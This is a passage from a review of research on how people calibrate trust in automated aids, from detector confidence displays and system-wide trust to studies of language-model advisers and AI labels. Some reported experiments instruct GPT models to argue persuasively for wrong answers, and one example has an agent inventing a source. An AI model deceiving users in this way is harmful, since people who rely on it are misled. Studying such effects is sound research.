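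Participants' extra trust in the expert aid was not significantly greater for poor images, but the aid's effect on compliance did depend on image quality. People may trust an expert system more in all conditions but need its help only when they cannot make out the image themselves. This interpretation fits Lee and Moray's finding on self-confidence.

Spain defined optimal compliance as matching, meaning that participants should report a target on 75% of the images when confidence was 75%. By this standard, participants with the expert aid complied too much when the images were poor, reporting targets on 82% at 75% confidence and 64% at 50%. But as the arithmetic above shows, matching does not produce the most correct answers. If participants had no evidence from the images, the extra reports at 75% confidence would have raised the expected score from 15 to nearly 16 out of 24, and those at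 50% would not have changed it. Participants' total scores did not differ significantly between the expert and novice aids.

Participants also complied too much at 25% confidence, and here it would have lost them points. For a participant who cannot read the images, each report of a target at 25% lowers her expected score, so she does best by never reporting one.

### Low confidence and low ability

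Participants trusted the aid most when its confidence was 75%, with an average rating of 3.07, compared with 2.57 at 50% and 2.49 at 25%. Spain concludes that participants mistook low confidence for poor ability. He describes judging the system by this percentage as an analogical way of forming trust.

If he is right, they overlooked useful information. When the aid showed 25%, three images in four had no target, so always answering "absent" would have been right as often as always answering "present" when it showed 75%. Only the 50% figure was useless. If trust had followed the value of the advice, it would have been high at both ends and low in the middle.

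Some participants' comments support Spain. Many said that they associated 25% with poor diagnostic ability, and that they relied on the aid only at 75% because they thought it was wrong at the lower levels. Their behaviour, however, suggests that they took the low figure as evidence that no target was there. Students who worked without an aid saw the same mix of images and reported a target about half the time in every set. If the aided students had ignored the 25% figure because they thought the aid was poor, they should have done much the same. Instead they reported a target on only 36% of those images, and were significantly less ready to answer "present" than the unaided group.

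The wording of the trust question may explain the contradiction. After each piece of advice, participants answered the question "Do you trust the system's diagnosis?" The diagnosis was always that a target could be present. A participant who correctly understood that a target was unlikely could reasonably give a low rating, which would express agreement with the percentage rather than doubt about the machine. Spain acknowledges that participants may not have considered the diagnosis and the confidence together, and that some may have rated the system as a whole.

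This reading also has a weakness. If the ratings reflected only how likely a target was, the rating at 50% should have been about halfway between the others, near 2.8, but it was much closer to the rating at 25%. Perhaps some participants rated the likelihood of a target and others rated the usefulness of the advice, which is lowest at 50%.

The instructions may have added to the confusion by explaining that 25% meant the aid had "little evidence that a target is present". A detector may have little evidence of a weapon in a bag because it examined the bag and found nothing suspicious, or because it could not examine the bag properly, and only the first is a reason to let the bag through.

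Spain recommends showing the confidence in whichever answer is more likely, so that "25% confident that a target is present" becomes "75% confident that a target is not present". He cites Yates and colleagues, who advise giving people who must choose between two answers only figures between 50% and 100%. He did not test the new wording, and he warns that people often misread negative statements. A good test would compare the two versions and ask participants separately how likely a target is and how far they trust the aid's judgement. If people confuse confidence with ability, the new wording should raise their trust without changing how likely they think a target is.

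### Stating accuracy in advance

Giving people an accuracy figure before they start is simpler than showing confidence on every case, but the figure can take several forms. A screener could be told that the weapon detector in the earlier example "catches 90% of weapons", "is right about 90% of bags" or "is correct on one flag in 12". All three are true, but screeners would respond to them very differently.

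Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared such statements in an experiment with 60 participants. Each participant kept a drifting circle in the centre of a screen while looking for people in photographs from simulated drones. An imperfect detector called out "Danger" when it identified a threat. Participants could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second, so they had to decide when to interrupt the tracking task to check the photographs and when to rely on the detector.

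Some participants learned the detector's overall accuracy. Others learned its predictive values, meaning how often a threat was present when the alarm sounded and absent when it stayed silent. A third group learned its hit rate and correct rejection rate. Participants who knew the overall accuracy or the predictive values relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than the third group.

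Predictive values can guide an operator's decision directly because they give the probability that an alarm is true. To work this out from a hit rate, the operator must also know how common threats are and combine the figures using Bayes' rule, which people find difficult. Du and colleagues suggest that differences in the type of figure participants received may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Participants' trust and reliance improved when Wang and colleagues told them how often a combat identification system's "unknown" signal was correct. Bagheri and Jamieson gave people what was effectively a hit rate, described as "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", and found no evident benefit.

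Stated accuracy can also change people's opinion of a system they have already used. Du and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in 200 slides with the help of a human or automated aid. Afterwards, half were told how many errors the aid had made. These participants rated both kinds of aid more favourably than those who relied only on memory. Participants may have remembered more errors than had occurred, as the perfect automation schema would predict for the automated aid. The schema does not explain why ratings of the human aid were also higher among participants told its error count.

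A higher rating after seeing the count of errors is better calibrated only if participants had underestimated the aid. If they had already judged it accurately, the increase would be overtrust. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* (2022) mentions an experiment in which people relied more on a mobile device when it showed reliability information. That increase, too, is an improvement only if the device was reliable enough to justify it.

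### Graded alarms in luggage screening

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave people information about both accuracy and confidence in a simulated subway checkpoint. Participants knew in advance whether their aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each screened 100 images with an aid that displayed "Danger" or "Safe", and another 100 with a likelihood alarm that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when it was less certain. Three bags in ten contained a forbidden item.

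The frequencies that Zhou set for the likelihood alarm show what each message meant.

| Message | Bags with a forbidden item, 70% reliable aid | Bags with a forbidden item, 90% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 9 of 13 | 24 of 27 |
| Warning | 12 of 29 | 3 of 7 |
| Possible safe | 7 of 35 | 2 of 9 |
| Safe | 2 of 23 | 1 of 57 |

A "Warning" was more often false than true even when the aid was 90% reliable. Someone who had only the aid's messages and considered both kinds of error equally bad should therefore have reported an item only after "Danger". With the 70% reliable aid, this would have given 75 correct answers out of 100, compared with 70 for following the simpler aid. With the 90% reliable aid, the gain would have been only one correct answer, from 90 to 91.

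With the 90% reliable aid, participants distinguished dangerous bags from safe ones significantly better with two messages than with four. Their average *d′* with four messages was 1.87, while the aid would have scored 2.56 on its own. With the 70% and 80% reliable aids, performance did not differ significantly between two and four messages. Perhaps the uncertain messages led participants to question a system that they should have followed, but Zhou had only six participants at each level of reliability. One or two people with an unusual strategy could have produced this result, so the experiment needs repeating with a larger group.

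More stages can also make an alarm harder to use. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey point out that people may simplify a four-stage alarm by treating the two higher stages alike and the two lower stages alike, which would reduce it to a two-stage alarm.

### Better calibration or a different level of trust

A remedy improves calibration only if it helps people tell good advice from bad. If it makes a screener accept more of both correct and wrong advice, or reject more of both, it has only raised or lowered her overall trust. Counting how often people agree with a system, without separating correct from wrong advice, doesn't show whether calibration improved or only the level of trust changed.

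In an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display showed how the aid had weighed the vehicles' speed, fuel use and risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed which conditions the aid had taken into account and their predicted effects on each vehicle. About half the students also saw a confidence rating for each recommendation, either "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

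Stated confidence did not make students' decisions more accurate overall, although it changed how much they relied on the aid. When the aid was only "somewhat" confident, students rejected more of its wrong recommendations but also more of its correct ones. They also took longer and felt that they were working harder.

Showing the aid's reasoning did improve accuracy. Students also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. A student who can see that the aid has allowed for fog but not for a strong current can check the relevant part of its calculation. With only a confidence figure, she would know that something may be wrong but not what to check. But explanations can also increase agreement with wrong advice. In earlier experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues found that fuller information made people more inclined to agree in general, and that it helped them accept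 correct advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. They also cite a study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which fuller information made people worse at distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice.

A display can also fail because people do not act on it. In Okamura and Yamada's *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), participants could inspect roads for potholes themselves or leave the job to a drone's automatic system. When the weather turned bad, the screen became hard to see through and an indicator showed that the system's reliability had dropped sharply. Participants who had only the indicator kept using the automatic system about as often as before, although they would have done better by hand. Four other groups also received a prompt when their choices suggested that they trusted the system too much or too little. In the bad weather, all four distinguished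 potholes from sound road better on average than participants without prompts, but the difference was statistically significant only for the group that received a verbal prompt. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups.

McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, by contrast, changed their decisions without a prompt when the aid's confidence changed. They were flight instructors dealing with a familiar danger, and a wrong decision could quickly lead to a stall. A screener who has spent an hour passing bags that the detector marks as safe may be more like the drone operators. If the detector's stated confidence falls from 95% to 60% when the holiday crowds arrive, she may need a prompt to look at the number.

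## Experiments on trust passing between systems of one kind

A screener who has watched one detector miss a pistol may think less of the same make of machine at the next checkpoint, although she has never seen the second machine work. In the experiments on "expert" and "novice" aids, a researcher supplied the category and participants applied it to a machine. Here the screener draws her own conclusion about a kind of machine from her experience of one and applies it to another. Her trust in the first detector is experience-based, while her trust in the second is analogical. In the earlier weighted average of category and record, the first machine's errors lower *c*, the accuracy she expects of the second before she sees it scan a bag.

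A screener who trusts a second detector less because the first made errors is mistaken only if the two machines' reliabilities are independent. In that case, the first detector's errors are not evidence about the second, and her trust lacks functional specificity because it does not follow the differences between them. Pilots could make the same mistake if they judged a new warning system by an older one's reputation.

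### One unreliable aid among several

People have *system-wide trust* when they treat several aids as a single unit, so that one aid's errors reduce their trust in the rest. They have *component-specific trust* when they judge each aid by its own reliability. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested which better describes operators. Their 36 participants monitored two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying an uncrewed aircraft. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes the journal version of Keller and Rice's study, in which the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable and an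 unreliable aid reduced trust in the reliable one.

Participants may have pooled the aids because the tracking task left them too little attention to keep separate counts, or because the unreliable aid made up half the system. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore dropped the tracking task and used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid that missed failures instead of raising false alarms. According to Rice and colleagues, the results were similar. Ignorance of the aids' reliability does not fully explain the pooling either. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) gave participants information and feedback about four aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Participants performed better overall, but their rates of agreement with the aids still showed largely system-wide trust.

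Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges. According to Rice and colleagues, one aid was either 100% or 70% reliable, and its errors were either false alarms or misses. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, report results from the same design, in which the other seven aids never failed. Both kinds of error affected how participants used the seven perfect aids, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did. If false alarms affected only trust in signals, they should have reduced compliance but not reliance.

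Simple averaging would have only slightly lowered the reliability that participants expected of the accurate aids in the larger systems. The table shows the reliability participants would expect if they weighted every aid equally, with one aid 70% reliable and the others perfect.

| Number of aids | Pooled estimate | Error for each perfect aid | Error for the 70% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points too low | 15 points too high |
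| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points too low | 22.5 points too high |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points too low | 26.25 points too high |

With eight aids, a participant who averaged across them would underrate the perfect ones by less than 4 points. The experiment may have been sensitive enough to detect such a small change, or participants may have given the faulty aid more than an eighth of the weight. The last column shows that in a large system of mostly good aids, pooling lowers trust in the good ones only slightly but can hide a bad one almost completely.

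### What pooling costs

Suppose two aids examine every bag. One looks for firearms and is right 95% of the time, and the other looks for explosives and is right 60% of the time. A screener who judges them by their average expects each to be right 77.5% of the time. Her trust is well calibrated for the pair, but she underrates the firearms aid by 17.5 points and overrates the explosives aid by the same amount.

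How much this harms her performance depends on how well she would do alone. The table assumes she is equally good at both tasks, either follows an aid or ignores it, and makes 100 judgements of each kind.

| Her own accuracy | Correct out of 200 with separate estimates | What she does if she pools | Correct out of 200 if she pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 185 | Ignores both aids | 180 |
| 80% | 175 | Ignores both aids | 160 |
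| 75% | 170 | Follows both aids | 155 |
| 65% | 160 | Follows both aids | 155 |

In every row, the best policy is to follow the firearms aid and ignore the explosives aid. The screener who is right 80% of the time loses 15 correct judgements by ignoring a good aid (disuse), and her colleague who is right 75% of the time loses the same number by following a bad one (misuse). The loss is greatest, at about 17, when a screener's own accuracy is close to the pooled estimate. There is no loss when her accuracy is below 60% or above 95%, because she should then treat both aids the same way.

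Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) report in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* that, in a flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller (2011), system-wide trust worsened participants' performance with every subsystem, regardless of its reliability.

### When people keep systems apart

Some experiments have found component-specific trust rather than pooling. In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurization plant, one of three subsystems occasionally failed, and operators' trust in it changed without a matching change in their trust in the other two. Lopez and colleagues point out that this research ran over several days, as did the experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues, which also found component-specific trust. Most later studies gave students less than an hour with the system. People may trust aids as a group at first, then judge each one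 separately as they learn its record.

Pressure from a time limit, a hard main task or a second task may also matter. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people under such pressure may feel they can keep up only by relying on the automation completely, which would leave them little freedom to treat its parts differently. Rice and Geels had removed the second task, so their result is evidence against it being the whole explanation.

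Making the aids look different has not been enough to stop trust from passing between them. Kluck and colleagues (2018) had participants identify targets with four uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft differed in colour, wing shape and size for half the participants, but both groups showed system-wide trust. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) gave participants feedback on each component's performance. Participants then trusted the components to different degrees, but one unreliable component still lowered their trust in the reliable ones.

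In an experiment by Lopez and colleagues, 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or by delegating a room to a voice assistant. One group had a single assistant for the whole house, and the other had an assistant with a different name and voice in each room. The automation worked perfectly in every room for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living-room automation was right only 60% of the time. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

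| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living-room automation | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the other three (average) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Trials on which students used the living-room automation | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Trials on which students used each of the others (average) | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

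Students' trust in the accurate rooms rose with one voice but did not change significantly with four. Lopez and colleagues interpret the rise as system-wide trust, because opinions of the accurate rooms changed when only the living room's reliability had. But if students had pooled the rooms into one estimate, they should have trusted the accurate ones less, as participants did in the gauge experiments. The one-voice group seems to have contrasted the rooms instead. Lopez and colleagues cite a study by Ross (2008) in which a reliable subsystem also gained trust when paired with an unreliable one.

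The rise also made students' trust more accurate. The other three rooms never failed, so an average trust of 65 was more appropriate than 42, and the one-voice group distinguished good rooms from bad more sharply. Lopez and colleagues consider whether these students were improving their calibration, but prefer their own explanation. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence that separate voices protect trust in accurate systems, because the single voice did not damage it. The number of voices also had no reliable effect on how often students used the automation.

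### Hearing about one failure

Participants in the gauge experiments could watch each aid at work, but people more often hear about a failure and have to decide what it implies for systems they know nothing about. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake because the automation controlling them had failed. Everyone rated their trust in that automation and in the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video monitor. Another 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and for some of them the low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. They rated the light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

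Rice and colleagues report that the failure reduced trust in the other devices in both scenarios. The failure had a large overall effect, accounting for about a third of the variance not explained by other factors, but that figure includes ratings of the device that had failed. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in the other devices. Age, gender and income did not predict the loss, but only about 50 people in the first study and 60 in the second read about the failure, too few to rule out modest differences.

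It is also debatable whether these participants made a mistake. The same airline maintains the whole aircraft, and the same rental company maintains the whole car. A passenger who learns that the oxygen masks dropped for no reason has some evidence of poor maintenance, which could also affect the landing gear.

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants to test whether people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. In the first study, people read an article based on a real news story from Arkansas, where a recalculation had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and half that a person had. They rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) employed by Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. Other studies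 used different benefits and groups of participants. In the table, *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Decision and participants | Number | Algorithm | Person | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, online workers | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security, representative US sample | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Unemployment fraud, people in computing and technology | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
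| Unemployment benefits, online workers | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Family benefits, parents and expectant parents | 201 | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |

Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that algorithms are much alike. In the study of unemployment benefits, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are (5.60 against 4.46, *d* = 0.96), and these ratings statistically accounted for the difference in expected failure. Participants' knowledge of AI made no reliable difference. But they rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so some may have called algorithms alike to justify their prediction.

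None of these comparisons included a group that had not read about a failure. Participants might have expected more errors from Kentucky's algorithm than from its employee even before they read about Arkansas. In some studies, Longoni and colleagues tried to address this by telling all participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate. But that figure covered all calculations, so participants could still have believed that algorithms caused more than their share of the errors.

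A further experiment, with 403 people, provides better evidence. Some participants read that different contractors train the states' algorithms, which therefore have little in common. Their rating of the second algorithm was 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who had not read this, and it no longer differed reliably from the rating of a person. A general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite this information. The wording was heavy-handed, though. Participants read that the algorithms would be hard to group together, so some may have answered as they thought the researchers wanted.

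Human oversight also removed the difference. When a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help, participants rated the likelihood of error at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm alone. Because they were judging the person and the algorithm together, they may still have distrusted the algorithm but counted on the person to catch its mistakes.

Participants who read about an algorithm's failure were also less willing to apply for benefits that another algorithm would calculate. For family benefits, their willingness was 1.04 points lower on a 7-point scale than in the human condition. The expectation of another failure accounted for 0.31 points of this difference, so most of the reluctance had some other source, perhaps a dislike of having a machine decide.

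### When pooling is reasonable

One machine's errors are evidence about another when the two have a common cause of failure. Suppose a screener thinks a detector's software is equally likely to be good, and right on 95% of bags, or faulty, and right on 60%. She expects 77.5% accuracy. Faulty software is eight times as likely to get a given bag wrong (40% against 5%), so after a single error she should put the odds at 8 to 1 that it is faulty and expect

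(8 × 60% + 1 × 95%)/9 = 64%

If the detector at the next checkpoint runs the same software, she should expect 64% accuracy from it too, although she has never seen it judge a bag. If its software is unrelated, she should still expect 77.5%. If she thinks there is an even chance that they share software, she should expect about 71%. A correct answer would have raised her expectation by only 4 points, because good and faulty software both get most bags right. Giving errors more weight than successes can therefore be sound reasoning.

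People have better reason to extend their trust or distrust from one system to another when the two share a model than when they share only a maker, since one company can build good and bad products. They have even less reason when the systems only do the same job. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies build their own or hire different contractors. But if several agencies buy the same program, a citizen who reads that it failed in one state would be right to worry about the others.

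The case for pooling also weakens as a system builds up its own record. Longoni's participants knew nothing about the second algorithm, so the first was their best evidence. Participants in the gauge experiments could see that the perfect aids made no errors, so they had much less reason to let a neighbouring aid's errors affect their trust in the perfect ones.

Sometimes the systems depend on one another. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only while all its subsystems work, so an operator should stop using them all as soon as one becomes unreliable. If a task succeeds only when both the 95% aid and the 60% aid are right, and their errors are independent, it will succeed 57% of the time, well below even the pooled estimate of 77.5%.

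People can also treat systems as separate when they ought to group them. Suppose two detectors examine the same bag, each is right 80% of the time whether or not there is a weapon, and half the bags contain one. If their errors are independent and both report a weapon, the probability that there is one is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If they run the same software and make the same errors, the second report adds no information and the probability is still 80%.

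When a developer runs several AI agents on one language model and gives each a different name and role, users may struggle to judge whether one agent's error is a reason to distrust another. A user who catches the "researcher" inventing a source has good reason to check the "editor" as well if the fault lies in the model they share, but much less reason if it lies in a search tool that only the "researcher" uses. She cannot tell from the names where the fault lies, and they may encourage her to treat agreement between the agents as independent confirmation.

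## Experiments with language models and other current AI advisers

The "expert" aids in the older experiments gave a one-word answer, sometimes with a percentage. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes its advice as prose. It can give reasons and reply to objections, and it may sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong. A screener who asks such an assistant about a shadow in a bag sees a label ("AI assistant"), an answer and an argument together, and any of them could persuade her. To measure the effect of the label, researchers have to separate it from the effect of the writing.

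### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people's reliance on a language model changes as they use it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the participants were psychology students and the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer, whether true or false.

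In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always contradicted the student, and Jones and colleagues counted how often students adopted its answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

| Experiment | Confidence in own answer to the last question | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
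|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback (123 students) | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback (128 students) | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | High | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | High | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much more on an adviser with a good record, but without it the record made no reliable difference. In Experiment 3, the consistently wrong adviser's 10-point advantage among students without feedback could easily be due to chance (*p* = .35). Experiment 3 is the best evidence that feedback caused the difference, because its 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

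In Experiment 3, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always got it wrong, whatever its record. This means that 67% of the students whose adviser had been right four times gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. A good record justifies more trust in the next answer, but it also makes people more likely to accept a rare error.

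Students were on average 95% sure of that last answer. Suppose a student takes her own confidence at face value and expects the adviser to be right a proportion *a* of the time, independently of her. When it contradicts her, the probability that it is right is

0.05*a*/(0.05*a* + 0.95(1 − *a*))

If a student is 95% sure of her answer and an adviser that is right 90% of the time disagrees, the adviser has only a 32% chance of being right. Based on reliability alone, she should switch only if she expects the adviser to be right more than 95% of the time. But across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If she knew this, she would start from a 55% chance of being right, and the same adviser would be right in 88% of disagreements. Deferring to a good adviser on such questions is therefore sensible, even against a strong belief. Jones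 and colleagues had chosen the questions to be hard, and students in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

### Whether trust is only lost

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In Experiment 1, when students disagreed with an adviser that was always wrong, they adopted its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. With an adviser that was always right, the rate rose from 80% to 95%. In Experiment 2, students got no feedback, and their reliance on the adviser didn't change systematically.

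The conclusion is too strong in one respect. In Experiment 3, the always-right adviser succeeded 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without it, a gap that chance would rarely produce with about 50 students in each group. Learning that the adviser had been right seems to have made it more persuasive. Experiments 1 and 2 could hardly show such a gain because reliance was already near its ceiling. In Experiment 4, the planned test found no significant rise in reliance on a helpful model, but it compared first conversations in which the model was mostly right with last conversations in which it was right half the time. In a fairer comparison by Jones and colleagues, reliance rose from 74% to 90%, although the result depended on which first conversations they used.

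Students in Experiment 2 noticed some errors even without feedback. On a 7-point scale of how often the adviser said incorrect things, they gave the always-right adviser 3.0 and the always-wrong adviser 4.0, yet they followed both equally. In Experiment 3's first four conversations without feedback, students adopted true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48%, but this resistance to false answers did not carry over to the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

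Students sometimes relied on an adviser even when they knew its record was bad. In Experiment 1, students with feedback rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still adopted 61% of its final answers. With only two possible answers, an adviser known to be always wrong is as useful as a perfect one, because the student can choose the opposite. Most students did not do this. They also could not tell whether the adviser was making honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them. The difference matters because an adviser's honest mistake on one topic is weaker evidence that it will be wrong on the next.

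### Working without feedback

Many users of AI advice resemble the students who never learned the answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, point out that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out. In such work, a misleading label may therefore go uncorrected for a long time.

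Reliance can also fall without any evidence of error. Wolczynski and colleagues had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on every decision or skipped some at random. The advice was always appropriate, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves financial experts accepted less of the advice as the series went on, though the decline was smaller when the AI skipped some decisions. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with one's own judgement. A drop in use is therefore weak evidence that people have discovered a system's faults, particularly among people who are confident in themselves.

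### A name with no argument

Experiment 3 included a condition close to a pure label. Instead of having a conversation, some students saw only the line "The LLM Assistant says:" (LLM stands for large language model) and an answer. Without feedback, this changed the final answers of 19% of students when the assistant's earlier answers had been right and 16% when they had been wrong. Random switching would have produced about 3%. Conversations without feedback changed the final answers of 38% and 48% of students, respectively.

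The name "LLM Assistant" was enough to make about one in six students abandon a firmly held belief, and conversation more than doubled the effect. The two conditions differed in label as well as argument, since the instructions for the conversations referred only to "an advisor". But if the label had been what persuaded students, the single line that carried it should have persuaded more of them than the unlabelled conversation did.

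With feedback, the line persuaded 25% of students after a good record and 6% after a bad one. The benefit of a good record was not significantly smaller than in conversation. Jones and colleagues take this to mean that students learned how well the adviser's answers predicted the truth, much as the older participants learned about a detector, and that long exchanges did not build a special kind of trust. Conversation did help students without feedback judge the first four questions. They accepted true answers more readily than false ones when the adviser had to argue for them, but not when they saw only the line.

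### Human and machine advisers in the same conversation

For Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. The adviser was either the model or another participant, and had been right in either all or half of the four earlier conversations. Everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, participants' final answers matched the adviser's 83% of the time when the adviser was the model and 65% of the time when it was a person.

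The instructions called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", so this difference is not a label effect. Participants may still have categorised the adviser for themselves. Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to the model correctly said that it was an AI, perhaps because its messages were about four times as long as a person's but arrived just as quickly. The best evidence on whether this belief mattered comes from the participants with human advisers, 53% of whom wrongly thought they had been talking to an AI. On the last question, the adviser persuaded about half of this group and about half of those who recognised a person. Believing that the adviser was an AI did not measurably increase persuasion, although the groups were small and participants reported their belief only at the end.

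The human advisers were also a weak comparison group. They were ordinary participants who argued for assigned answers, and in 48% of conversations they had to argue against their own initial answer. As in the studies of algorithm aversion and appreciation, the result depends on which humans the machine is compared with, and a physicist might have done better than both these advisers and the machine.

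A good record increased reliance on the model far more than reliance on human advisers. On the last question, participants followed the always-right model 90% of the time and the half-right one 55%. The corresponding figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%. One possible reason is that people expect machines as a category to behave consistently, so a machine's past answers tell them more about its next one. Jones and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that human advisers who had been right could not explain why and so lost the credit they had earned.

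The four experiments show how quickly people learn about an AI adviser, but none compared an "expert" AI with an ordinary one, so they do not show how a title would change what people expect of it. Participants earned nothing for correct answers.

### Financial advice under true and false labels

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) varied the label and the writing style separately. The study used eight money problems, each with three versions of advice that shared the same facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation. The "AI" version was neutral and analytical, the "expert" version was structured around principles, and the "peer" version was informal and drew on personal experience. The 285 participants saw the advice with a correct label (AI Financial Assistant, Certified Financial Planner or Online Community Forum),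 a false label or no label. Each participant rated advice on four problems.

Even without labels, participants preferred the expert-style advice to the AI-style advice on eight of ten ratings, including trust and willingness to rely on it. The largest difference, 0.60 standard deviations, was in how well the advice fitted the person's situation. Correct labels did not significantly change the gaps between styles.

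False labels had a more limited effect. AI-style advice scored 0.42 standard deviations higher under a human label than with no label, both for fit and for overall quality. A correct AI label raised the rating for fit almost as much, by 0.40, so having any stated source may have mattered more for fit than which source it was. The result for overall quality is better evidence that a human label helps, especially since the rating rose by 0.47 when the advice was labelled as a certified planner's. Neither kind of label reliably changed trust or willingness to follow the advice.

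The clearest differences between writing styles appeared when the label was "AI". Kapadia and colleagues suggest that people examine advice more closely when they think a machine produced it and defer more when they think an expert did. Chaiken's model predicts such deference to credentials. But the analysis was descriptive and compared many ratings in small groups, so this explanation is a hypothesis to test. Participants also judged advice to fictional people and made no financial decisions.

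In an experiment reported in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants read health texts written by people or by a language model, each correctly or incorrectly labelled "human" or "AI". They trusted the model's texts more than the human ones, and texts labelled "human" more than those labelled "AI". The two effects were additive, so trust was highest for a model's text labelled "human" and lowest for a human text labelled "AI". Among texts labelled "AI", average trust was 3.78 for the model's and 3.56 for the human ones, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

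The financial study appears to contradict this, since its AI style did worse than its expert style. But Kapadia and colleagues wrote their AI-style text to fit a specification of how an AI sounds, while the health study used text that a model had produced. A developer can change how a model writes with a few lines of instructions, so neither result shows how people respond to machine writing in general.

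### An "expert AI model" as political adviser

Labels can also fail to affect persuasion even when people notice and believe them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans for their views on a little-debated policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after they read a message in its favour. GPT-4o wrote every message. Some participants read that the message came from "an expert AI model", others read that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest read nothing about its author.

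The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label reduced this effect by 1.0 point compared with the human label (95% confidence interval from a 2.9-point reduction to a 0.8-point increase). The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points. The experiment rules out a large reduction from the AI label, but the label could still have reduced the messages' effect by a quarter. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the word "expert", because no group was told that the author was an ordinary AI model. Gallegos and colleagues collected the data in July 2024 and caution that reactions may change as people become more familiar with AI.

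Readers could assess the argument itself, so its source may have mattered less. *LLM or Human?* (2026) similarly reports that readers' trust in research summaries did not vary significantly with how much they thought a language model had been involved.

### Specialists, generalists and familiar names

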